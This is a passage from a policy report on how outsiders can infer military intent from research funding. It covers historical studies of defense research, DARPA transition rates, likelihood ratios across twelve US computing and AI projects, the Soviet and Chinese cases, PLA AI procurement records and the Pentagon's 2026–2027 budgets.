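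Hindsight's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a sponsor's identity indicates about later military use. Between 1945 and 1963, the Pentagon spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. The Pentagon directly funded 85 percent of the events, or about 60 events per $1 billion, compared with about 18 per $1 billion for the other funders, a ratio of 3.4. The ratio for a university grant is probably much lower, because the Pentagon's total included a great deal of engineering for weapons it had already decided to build.

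The universities may have contributed more through their graduates than through their results. The 23 universities that did most of the Pentagon's academic research awarded 25 percent of American doctorates but had trained 50 percent of the Ph.D. holders whom the teams identified as important contributors. These were probably strong universities anyway, so the funding doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the figures suggest that paying for research partly to train experts had some success.

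According to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), a draft that circulated in Washington called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small". The NSF and the government's Office of Science and Technology, which defended basic science, expressed concern about this finding. The released version said instead that recent science had contributed most "when the effort was oriented". The numbers were the same, but the new wording gave basic researchers much less to object to.

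### The National Science Foundation's reply

The NSF commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five innovations to their origins: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping molecules in a frozen solid. About 70 percent of the research events were *non-mission* research, which scientists had done without a practical goal, according to a summary in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine.

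| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 weapons and other military equipment | Five innovations, none of them a weapon |
| How far back it went | Mostly to 1945, and to 1935 for some science | To the 1850s |
| Share of basic work | 9% of events were science | About 70% of events were non-mission research |
| Delay | About 9 years for directed basic research, and 20 or more for some undirected research | Non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation |

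Ferrites are magnetic ceramics, and computer designers in the 1950s used small rings of them to store data, as in Whirlwind's memory. TRACES began their history with crystal chemistry in 1895 and followed it through ceramics, telecommunications and the theory of magnetism, with most of the events in the 1930s. Hindsight would have left out nearly all of this, because if an older weapon had used a cruder form of a technology, it went back only to the time of that weapon, and otherwise it usually stopped around 1945.

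The period a study covers can greatly change its result. Suppose 100 pieces of research contributed to a new radar. Researchers did 40 of them in the past 20 years, 36 to improve radar and 4 out of curiosity. They did the other 60 earlier, all out of curiosity. A study that goes back 20 years would correctly attribute 10 percent of the research to curiosity, while one that goes back a century would attribute 64 percent, also correctly.

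The window may not explain the whole disagreement. As the article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine points out, if Hindsight had simply cut off a large body of older science, its events should have become more common toward the early edge of its window, but they became rarer. This is a reasonable objection, although Hindsight's rule about older weapons would have removed many early events.

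TRACES had its own bias, because its researchers stopped counting research once the innovation appeared. Much of the practical research on a technology comes later, so the true share of non-mission research was probably below 70 percent, as IEEE Technology and Society Magazine notes. The two studies also used different categories. Hindsight could count basic research on a known military problem as science, but TRACES would have called it mission-oriented.

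Both studies counted events without weighing their importance. Hindsight counted the transistor and a better way to weld aluminum as one event each. This is a serious flaw, according to the article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, because the transistor changed almost everything that came after it. The Pentagon argued that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the rest of the circuit still depended on bulky, leaky parts. That's true of any single missile, but it is less convincing for a whole generation of weapons, since engineers needed the transistor and could have managed without most of the small improvements.

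The two results are fairly consistent. Research without a practical goal does end up in weapons, but often 20 or 30 years later, when the officials who funded it have retired. Those officials can't have been planning a weapon that nobody had thought of yet. Research that engineers will use within a decade usually addresses a known problem, so its funding is better evidence of what the sponsor intends.

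Neither study can show how likely a given piece of research is to lead to a weapon, because both worked backward from things that succeeded. Hindsight roughly estimated that the research behind its 20 systems cost about $600 million of the $10 billion that the Pentagon spent. The rest may have led to other weapons or to nothing. Forty years later, *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) drew on a follow-up study of the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and two missiles, all in service with the Army.

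### How many programs reach a user

A study can avoid this problem by listing programs when they begin and waiting to see what happens. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001) did this for the 18 programs DARPA started in fiscal 1991. Twelve, or 67 percent, produced something an armed service adopted. Based on the record of commercial product development, Richardson would have expected 18 to 25 percent.

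The high rate has several possible explanations. Five of the 18 programs existed to insert a technology into a military system, and four were consortia in which companies shared the cost. Without those nine, the rate falls to 56 percent. Richardson also counted a technology as a success once a major development program had adopted it, even if no soldier had used it yet. The researchers also looked harder at 1991 than at any other year. Their earlier list of DARPA's transitions in the 1990s included only half of the successes they eventually found among the 1991 programs.

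DARPA, which paid for Richardson's study, had already published its own list of dozens of technologies that moved to the armed services (DARPA 1997). The list includes no failures, and DARPA took credit liberally, including the M16 rifle even though it did not invent it.

In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), GAO, the auditing agency that had reviewed the Mansfield Amendment, considered 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014. GAO couldn't calculate a reliable transition rate because DARPA defined and recorded transitions inconsistently. The Pentagon declined to make the changes GAO recommended.

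GAO found in 2013 that other Pentagon programs, set up to speed technology to users, reported an average success rate of more than 70 percent, but most of them chose technologies that were already fairly mature. The Rapid Innovation Program, which mainly funds small businesses, did worse. Nextgov's *Many Projects in Pentagon’s Emerging Tech Program Still Stuck in Development* (2015) reports that GAO checked 44 of the program's completed projects and found that 22 had reached a military program, a contractor or the commercial market. The Pentagon's own estimate was similar. GAO reported that military users had promised later funding for 88 of the 175 projects from fiscal 2011.

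| Group | Share that transitioned |
|---|---|
| DARPA programs begun in fiscal 1991 | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| The same group without insertion programs and consortia | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Programs for fairly mature technology, 2013 | More than 70% on average |
| Completed Rapid Innovation projects from fiscal 2011 | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| DARPA programs completed in fiscal 2010 to 2014 | No reliable figure |

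These percentages should not be applied to a professor's grant. Nearly 90 percent of the successful DARPA products in Richardson's study had reached at least the stage of a prototype tested in realistic conditions. Richardson did not know how many of DARPA's failures had also reached that stage, so we cannot calculate a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a prototype predicts military use.

The term "transition" also covers more than militarization. Since 2022, the Pentagon's definition has included handing a technology to industry or another government agency. As of August 2025, officials were still working on a department-wide system for tracking transitions, according to GAO.

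Of the DARPA products that reached the armed services in the 1990s, about 60 percent went straight to the offices that buy equipment. Another 30 percent went through companies that first invested their own money, and only 10 percent went through a military research laboratory. An outsider who looked for these transitions only in the laboratories' budgets would therefore have missed about 90 percent of them.

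GAO examined ten DARPA programs closely and identified four factors behind successful transitions. The two most important were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally evident when a program began. Ten programs are too few to prove much, but the importance of demand is consistent with Hindsight, where a group working on a practical application had usually defined the problem before researchers solved it.

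### From papers to patents

None of these studies starts with published university research and tracks its later use. The closest AI study is *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, which Kalluri and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They collected more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference and more than 23,000 patents that cited those papers. Most of the papers and patents they examined in detail involved data about human bodies or body parts. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, the number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance rose fivefold.

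The study is good evidence that open research on recognizing people and objects contributes to surveillance technology, but weaker evidence about armed forces. The conference grew several times larger over those decades, which accounts for some of the increase. A patent also does not show that anyone built the device, let alone that an army bought it, and a company may cite a paper without having relied on it.

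Kalluri and colleagues also found the pattern across institutions and subfields, not just in a few rogue organizations. That supports their view that the whole field bears some responsibility. But a sign that appears almost everywhere has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it does little to help an outsider tell a military plan from ordinary computer vision. A study that compared papers with and without military funding would be more useful.

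### Twelve projects compared

The twelve computing and AI projects below, which American defense agencies funded between the 1940s and 2017, include failures as well as successes, so they allow a rough calculation of how often funding came before militarization. Three were products that DARPA promised the armed services in the 1980s under Strategic Computing: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, a computer assistant for fighter pilots (the Pilot's Associate), and battle-management software that helped the headquarters of the Navy's Pacific Fleet track which ships were ready for action. Military planners used another, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), to schedule the movement of troops and equipment during the buildup against Iraq in 1990 and 1991.

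A project counts as militarized here if the armed forces, or an intelligence unit serving them, used the result in their regular work, even on a small scale. A sign counts only if it appeared before the first such use. "User pays" means the organization that would use the result put its own money or staff into the project. "Development budget" means budget category 6.4 or later, or its equivalent in earlier decades. Unclear entries count as "no" in the totals.

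| Project | Stated military purpose | User pays | Named threat with a deadline | Development budget | Production contractor | Militarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlwind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine translation | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| ARPANET | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Naval battle management | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| DART | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
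| Project Maven | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Perceptron | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Speech understanding | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Self-driving land vehicle | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Pilot's Associate | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Vehicle contests | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| PAL | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| **Total, militarized** | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | |
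| **Total, not militarized** | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | |

Several of these entries are judgment calls. The ARPANET gets a "yes" in the first column even though its 1968 plan mentioned military needs only briefly. The perceptron's user was the CIA's photo center rather than an armed service. DARPA's 1997 list includes the Pilot's Associate as a transition to the Air Force, but the Air Force never put it into service in a fighter.

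To count in the threat column, a case needs both an enemy and a date. For Whirlwind, the enemy was the Soviet bomber force. The National Research Council lists the 1949 Soviet bomb and the Korean War among the events that created demand for military computing, and NSC 68, a 1950 government policy paper, treated 1954 as the year of greatest danger. DART's users were hurrying to move an army to Saudi Arabia. Maven's first task was to help in the campaign against the Islamic State, and its team aimed to have software in a war zone by the end of 2017. The vehicle contests had a date, Congress's 2015 goal for unmanned ground vehicles, but it wasn't tied to a particular enemy.

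### What a weak sign and a strong sign are worth

Half of the projects in the table were militarized, but that rate results from which projects were included, so a starting estimate has to come from elsewhere. A reasonable figure is 20 percent, which is within the range Richardson took from commercial product development.

A stated military purpose appeared in all six militarized projects and in all six others, so it doesn't help distinguish the two groups. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the estimated probability of militarization stays at 20 percent. If the ARPANET's brief mention of military needs is too little to count, the ratio drops to 0.83 and the estimate to about 17 percent, but a drop that small isn't meaningful when it depends on one disputed entry. The military relevance statements of 1970 also don't help distinguish the groups.

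A user contributed its own money or staff to five of the six militarized projects and to one of the six others, so the likelihood ratio is 5/6 divided by 1/6, or 5. If the starting odds of militarization are 1 to 4, a user's contribution raises them to 5 to 4, and the estimated probability rises from 20 percent to about 56 percent. If no user contributes money or staff, the ratio is 1/6 divided by 5/6, or 0.2, and the probability falls from 20 percent to about 5 percent.

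Luck could have produced part of this pattern. If the six "yes" entries in the user column were assigned to the twelve projects at random, at least five would fall on militarized projects in 37 of the 924 possible arrangements, so a result this strong would occur about 4 percent of the time.

The ratio also depends heavily on how individual programs are classified. DARPA worked with military users to turn parts of PAL into operational tools, which could fairly count as a user's contribution. The sign would then appear in two of the six failures, lowering the ratio to 2.5 and the estimate to 38 percent. Accepting DARPA's claim that the Pilot's Associate was a success would give a ratio of about 3.6 and an estimate of 47 percent. The sign is still informative in both cases, but the ratio of 5 is not a precise measurement.

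A named threat with a deadline looks like an even better predictor of militarization, since it appeared in three of the six militarized projects and none of the other six. The raw ratio is infinite, which twelve projects can't justify. A common remedy is to add half a case to each of the four counts, which gives 3.5 out of 7 for the militarized projects and 0.5 out of 7 for the others, a ratio of 7. Multiplying this by the ratio of 5 for user money to get a combined ratio of 35 would be wrong, because the two signs overlap. All three projects with a deadline also had a paying user, probably because the threat led the user to pay.

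Only Whirlwind clearly moved into a development budget and had a production contractor hired before its first military use. These two steps should be the strongest signs, because both are costly signals. For the other successes, the armed forces started with a prototype, a network already running, or software that a contractor adapted along the way. Big production contracts came later, if at all. Palantir's first large contract for the Maven Smart System dates from 2024, more than six years after Maven's software reached Somalia.

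These two signs are therefore good reasons to expect military use, but for software, their absence is very weak evidence against it. Their absence is stronger evidence for aircraft and missiles, which need a factory line before they can enter service. An outsider who waited for a development budget would have anticipated the F-117A, had its budget been public, but not DART.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

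These twelve projects are a very small sample, and not a random one, because they are the ones that historians, journalists and DARPA itself have written about. Cheney and Van Atta give the same warning about their own nine cases, since DARPA publicizes its successes and people talk more freely about programs it has publicized. The sample leaves out small research grants that produced a few papers but were never written about. A user's money is a stronger sign of militarization than the table suggests if many of those grants had no paying user and no military result, but a weaker one if users often put a little money into projects that ended unnoticed.

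The projects also differ in kind. Whirlwind was a single machine, machine translation was a field with many research groups, and Maven began as an effort to apply existing technology. Dividing machine translation into its separate grants would make the list much longer, add many more failures, and change the ratios.

Some of the signs are themselves early stages of militarization. A headquarters that assigns its own planners to a software project has begun to adopt it, so use often follows. This makes the sign more reliable but may leave little time to act. DART, like Maven, would have given only a short warning, since it moved from prototype to wartime planning within months.

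The table also records whether a project ended up in military use, which isn't quite the same as whether a government intended it to. It is reasonable to count the perceptron as a false alarm, because it did not end up in military use, but the sign did correctly indicate what the CIA wanted.

Secret programs are the largest gap. Richardson documented 124 unclassified transitions over DARPA's first forty years and left out about 20 classified ones, a conservative guess based on interviews with former staff. Missing programs would mainly make the absence of a paying user less reassuring to an outsider. Suppose the armed forces secretly adopted three projects that the table lacks, and the public record showed only research grants for each. Money from a user would then be visible in five of nine militarized projects instead of five of six. Seeing no such money would lower the estimate from 20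 percent to about 12 percent, rather than to 5 percent.

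## How have rival governments read each other's research spending?

Governments had to guess at their rivals' weapons plans without a historian's hindsight, and those rivals had good reason to keep their plans secret. Governments sometimes started large programs based on these guesses. The amount a rival spent on research seldom helped much. It was more useful to know who the research was for and, in one famous case, what the rival had stopped publishing.

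### Why dual-use research is hard to read

Technology is *dual-use* if it serves both civilian and military ends, and nearly all technology does to some degree. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe asked why governments have managed to limit some dual-use weapons by treaty but not others. They compared 24 technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each one.

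| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range ballistic missiles: treaties face few obstacles | Warships: treaties work if they avoid intrusive inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: treaties work, but need intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: almost no treaties |

Heavy guns and armor distinguish a warship from a civilian ship, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did without inspectors. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and only someone inside can tell which it is doing. Governments have accepted inspectors at these plants because the visits reveal little about the rest of their forces. Anti-satellite weapons are both hard to identify and risky to open to inspection. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban would be impossible to verify because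 some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, and that inspections would reveal too much about American forces.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call the "dead zone", along with anti-satellite weapons. The signs of a military purpose would be hidden in source code, which governments would refuse to show to a rival.

Rival governments should find it even harder to infer intent from research than from finished weapons. A professor's algorithm for coordinating robots has no guns or armor to photograph, and the same equations suit warehouse carts and drones. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that large general-purpose AI models worsen the problem by making civilian products easier to convert to military use. For example, a language model that summarizes business reports can summarize intelligence reports with little extra work.

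A research contract can reveal a military purpose that the equations don't show, so a rival doesn't always need the source code. For example, a navy might pay for a robot algorithm and ask for a version that runs on submarines.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), considers how a government could make its intentions in AI believable. It could make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or pay upfront for something like a test center. It could accept a cost that continues for years, such as keeping records of how its data centers use AI chips. Or it could make an investment that pays for itself later, such as developing AI models that are easier to interpret.

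An ordinary research grant is none of these. Chip accounts would be much more convincing, but they are close to the kind of disclosure that Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse. A government whose AI research is civilian may therefore have no acceptable way to prove it.

### The missing fission papers

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, looked through recent foreign science journals and found that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck, so he had reason to expect a response to his work. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one, according to Scientific Russia's short biography *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

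He first had to rule out chance. If a journal normally prints ten papers a year on a subject, at random intervals, the probability of six months without one is about 0.7 percent, so a reader can be fairly sure that something has changed. He then had to rule out harmless causes, such as physicists leaving for other war work like radar, just as he had left his own laboratory for the army. A general shortage of physicists would have reduced the number of papers in every branch of physics, but the gap he noticed was in nuclear work.

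Flyorov's conclusion was right, partly because of when he drew it. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to withhold fission papers, mainly for fear of helping Germany, more than a year before President Roosevelt backed a full-scale effort to build a bomb. A Soviet reader who drew the same conclusion in the summer of 1940 would have mistaken a precaution for a weapons program. The silence lasted throughout the war. *Physical Review* did not print its papers on the discovery of plutonium until 1946, and its editor was still corresponding with officials about their release that April (APS News, 2024).

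Moscow also had warnings other than Flyorov's letter. In 1941, Soviet spies obtained a British report on the feasibility of a uranium bomb. The government recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project, so the missing papers probably mattered less to Stalin than to Flyorov.

Another Soviet physicist, Viktor Maslov of Kharkiv, had already written to the defense commissar in February 1941 to urge military work on atomic energy. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) cites recent research papers, most of them published abroad, as evidence that a chain reaction was possible. Such papers could show that a bomb might be possible, and their absence suggested that somebody was already trying to build one. The Soviet Union did not begin its bomb program until more than a year after the letter.

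### What would count as silence in AI?

In 1942, physicists' silence was strong evidence of work on a weapon because they had few other reasons to stop publishing. Competition gives AI companies another reason to withhold research. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. An intelligence analyst who treated every such decision as evidence of a weapon would usually be wrong.

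Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a field goes quiet in 90 percent of cases where a government is planning a weapon and in 5 percent of other cases. The likelihood ratio is then 18, and silence raises the chance of a weapons plan from 20 percent to 82 percent. If commercial secrecy raises that 5 percent to 60 percent, the ratio falls to 1.5 and silence raises the chance only from 20 percent to 27 percent, which makes it no more informative than a university grant.

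Silence would be more informative at a public university, where careers depend on publishing. A group that has published on drone swarms for years might suddenly stop, while keeping its staff and funding and still publishing on its other topics. If the group had founded a company, commercial secrecy might explain the change. Otherwise, secret work for a military customer would be a reasonable guess.

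*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. The requests are no longer online, which could be another kind of silence, though a weaker one. The PLA may have noticed that foreigners were reading them, or the pages may simply have expired.

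### The Soviet network that Moscow refused

American officials made the opposite mistake with Soviet computing by treating enthusiasm as a commitment. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an aide to President Kennedy, warned that an all-out Soviet effort in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, would give Moscow a tremendous economic advantage by 1970. Soviet scientists did have such plans. Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kyiv, spent the 1960s designing OGAS, a national computer network to collect economic data and help plan production.

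The Politburo refused to fund the full OGAS network in October 1970, after the finance minister had opposed it. Earlier, Colonel Anatoly Kitov had proposed letting military computers manage the economy in peacetime, and lost his post after the army rejected the idea. The armed forces, meanwhile, got computer networks for air and missile defense. An observer who judged Soviet military computing by the fate of OGAS would therefore have underestimated it. Judging the civilian economy by the publicity for cybernetics would have repeated Schlesinger's error. OGAS lacked a powerful user willing to pay for it, while air defense had such users from the start in the generals who ran it.

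### How missile defense led to the 863 program

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research effort to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". It became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which paid for work on lasers, sensors and the computers to direct them. Many scientists doubted it could ever stop a Soviet attack, and the United States never built the shield Reagan had described.

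Some Chinese scientists thought research for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a missile shield, might put the United States far ahead whether or not the shield worked. In March 1986 four of them, all veterans of China's nuclear, satellite or military optics programs, wrote to Deng Xiaoping, the country's leader. They argued that other countries were answering the American plan with technology programs, such as Western Europe's Eureka, and that China could not wait. Deng approved their proposal within days. It became the 863 program, named for the year and month of the letter, with a planned budget of about 10 billion yuan over 15 years.

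The program covered biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. In computing, it paid for work on speech recognition, Chinese character recognition, machine translation and "intelligent computers". The last goal was partly inspired by Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government program of the 1980s to build computers that could reason. The automation money went to robots and computer-controlled factories. The group working on intelligent computers soon turned to more conventional parallel machines, which split a calculation among several processors, and completed one called Dawning-1 in 1993.

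The division of responsibility within China's 863 program was a better guide to military intent than the program's origins or total budget. Deng wanted the program to put civilian uses first, and civilian officials ran five of its seven fields. The commission in charge of defense science ran the other two, space and lasers. An American analyst who looked only at the program's origins could have read it as a weapons program, since military scientists had proposed it in response to a military plan.

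Some of the civilian work gained military customers much later. Sugon, the company that grew out of Dawning, became a large maker of supercomputers, and in 2019 the United States put it on the Entity List, its export blacklist, because of military uses of its machines. In the 1990s the 863 program also paid the Shenyang Institute of Automation to develop underwater robots that could survey the deep seabed. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) reports that the same institute won four AI-related contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024. These links took about as long to appear as the undirected science in Project Hindsight took to reach a weapon, so we can infer very little from them about what Deng wanted in 1986.

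### Military-civil fusion

China's current policy makes the analyst's job harder by design. Deng's earlier policy of civil-military integration encouraged state weapons makers to produce civilian goods. Military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping made a pillar of defense policy, also lets the PLA draw on civilian companies and universities. Officials now use the phrase less often in public, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the goals. In July 2026, Xi told a Politburo session that the PLA should gradually build an "intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*).

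The Pentagon reads China's military-civil fusion policy broadly. Congress requires it to list companies it considers linked to the Chinese military, and WNYC's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* describes the June 2026 additions as a sign of growing wariness about private firms. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the Pentagon's stated grounds for listing Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were indirect ties to the agency that oversees state-owned companies and contributions to fusion through projects with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

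The Pentagon may have stronger, unpublished evidence. The stated grounds are weak on their own because that ministry also oversees China's telecommunications, software and car industries. A large Chinese technology company would probably have projects with it even if it did no work for the PLA.

The ministry also oversees seven universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, including Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University. They have close ties to weapons makers and do much military research, so a new defense grant to one of them is unsurprising. A military customer is more surprising at other institutions, and purchase records can reveal one.

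### What the Chinese military buys

McFaul and colleagues used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024, and checked a sample by hand. Of the 1,560 organizations that won a contract, they looked closely at the 338 that won at least two. The number of contracts for state-owned companies in the table is an estimate based on the study's averages.

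| Type of supplier | Organizations | Contracts | Known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

The Seven Sons won 114 of the university contracts, but more than half went to institutions outside both that group and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University seven. East China Normal University won five, although an Australian database of Chinese universities' military ties had rated it low risk.

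Purchase notices can be more specific than research budgets, which usually give only a field and a sum. A notice can include the customer, the task, the price and the winner, and the earlier request for proposals may add a deadline. For example, Harbin Engineering University, one of the Seven Sons, won a PLA contract for software to help a swarm of underwater vehicles keep formation when its mission changes. A paper on the same mathematics could be about ocean surveys, but the contract shows that the military is interested, though not how far that interest goes.

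In the requests that Probasco and colleagues read, the PLA asked for AI to find American ships and submarines, to make and detect deepfakes, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It also wanted software to help commanders make decisions, as the Maven Smart System does for American forces. An earlier CSET study found that the PLA regards the United States as both a "strong enemy" and a role model in AI, so some of these requests may be partly a response to American programs, as the 863 program was.

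Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls such documents "unusually direct evidence" of what the PLA's investments look like. They show what the PLA wants, but Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any request had led to a working system. Most requests had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. In the comparison of twelve American projects, a paying user was a good sign of later military use, but it would be a mistake to apply that ratio here, because a military that buys thousands of cheap trials probably expects many of them to fail.

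The records also cover only a small part of Chinese military spending and leave out secret contracts. The 2,090 notices that included a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. The PLA published 20 percent more AI-related notices from May to December 2024 than in the same months of 2023, which could mean that it was buying more or that it was publishing more of what it bought.

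Chip purchase records are harder to interpret. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchase records and found that the PLA kept acquiring advanced Nvidia chips years after the United States restricted their export. PLA units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), based partly on later contracts, describes opaque vendor networks and resale through third parties.

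Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* reported Nvidia's reply that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than the records show. That is a fair point about training the largest models, but a program that finds ships in satellite pictures can run on very few. A chip order also seldom shows what the buyer will do with the chips, since a military academy might want them for teaching. A $160,000 contract for swarm software is therefore better evidence of intent than a much larger order for hardware.

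### Is fusion weaker than it looks?

The same contract data support two opposite views of fusion. Companies that report no state ownership won almost half of the contracts in the table, which suggests that the policy is working. But state-owned companies received about 63 percent of the money, and 11 of the 15 suppliers with the most contracts were either state-owned or research institutions with defense ties. McFaul and colleagues note that state companies are still largely protected from competition for major weapons. Sichuan Tengden's sale of the TB-001 drone to the PLA is one of the first known sales of a complete weapon system by a supplier outside the state sector.

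Even the private share may be too high. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies reported about their own ownership, and they say many of these firms almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. Many of the PLA's requests also require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the young companies that fusion was supposed to attract.

The best evidence of open competition is that private companies won 61 percent of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, about the same as state companies at 63 percent. This evidence is limited, partly because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders. Some of the contests may also have been fixed, in which case the losing bids are not evidence of real competition. In November 2025 the PLA suspended four universities from military procurement after an investigation into bid-rigging, according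 to Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2025), and three of them were among the Seven Sons.

The problem goes well beyond universities. Wei's *PLA Rocket Force bans nearly 200 suppliers, evaluators after corruption investigation* reports that the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, banned 116 suppliers and 74 bid evaluators in late summer 2025. SecurityWeek's *China's Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* counts at least 21 penalties against cybersecurity companies between 2021 and 2026, all for bidding misconduct rather than faulty products.

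Fusion looks like a real policy that has reached many small suppliers but has not yet displaced the old weapons makers. Its weaknesses are good evidence of what the PLA can build but not of what it wants, since a government can badly want a capability and still buy it through a corrupt system. The bans may even be a sign of serious intent. When the PLA suspended Harbin Engineering University, it gave up a supplier of software for underwater swarms, at least temporarily. It would have had less reason to do so if it did not care whether the software worked.

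## What do the Pentagon's 2026 and 2027 budgets show?

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $344 billion for research and development in fiscal 2027, 2.4 times the 2025 amount, but proposed cutting funding for basic research. The largest new request is for drones and drone defenses, and nearly all of that money depends on a separate budget bill. The Pentagon gets its most capable AI models from companies, and a dispute with one of them revealed more about its plans than its AI research budget did.

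### Reading a line of the budget

The Department of War's R-1, its annual list of research programs, has this entry for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which coordinates the Pentagon's work on drones and counter-drone systems:

| Code | 2025 | 2026 | 2027, annual | 2027, one-time | 2027, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0604539D8Z | None | $226 million | $1.0 billion | $53.6 billion | $54.6 billion |

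In the code, 06 means a research program, 04 means category 6.4 (prototypes), and D8Z means the Office of the Secretary. Army codes end in A, Navy codes in N and DARPA codes in E.

The annual money would come from Congress's regular appropriations bills. The one-time money, which the R-1 calls "mandatory", would come from a law passed through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill by a simple majority. Congress passed such a law in 2025, and it supplied $65 billion of the 2026 research budget, including all the money the drone group received that year. The 2027 request assumes that Congress will pass another.

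### Where the growth is

| Category | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Share in 2025 | Share in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | $2.68 billion | $2.40 billion | $2.14 billion | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Applied research (6.2) | $6.23 billion | $7.94 billion | $6.09 billion | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Advanced technology development (6.3) | $9.75 billion | $17.48 billion | $17.44 billion | 6.8% | 5.1% |
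| Prototypes (6.4) | $35.73 billion | $42.38 billion | $103.81 billion | 24.9% | 30.2% |
| System development (6.5) | $23.94 billion | $36.46 billion | $48.32 billion | 16.7% | 14.1% |
| Operational systems (6.7) | $51.43 billion | $69.05 billion | $132.75 billion | 35.9% | 38.6% |
| Everything else | $13.59 billion | $34.68 billion | $33.13 billion | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| **Total** | $143.3 billion | $210.4 billion | $343.7 billion | 100% | 100% |

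Basic research's share of the total falls by two-thirds, mostly because the total grows so much. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the 2027 request for basic research would still have been 1.5 percent of it.

The drone group, classified programs, the Golden Dome missile shield, and a program to strengthen the Pentagon's suppliers account for about two-thirds of the $200 billion increase since 2025. The supplier program grows from less than $1 billion to $41.8 billion. According to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), it addresses shortages of supplies such as strategic minerals, batteries and metal castings, work that few people would call research. Without the supplier program and the drone group, basic research would make up 0.9 percent of the 2027 request, still about half its 2025 share.

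### How large is the cut to basic research?

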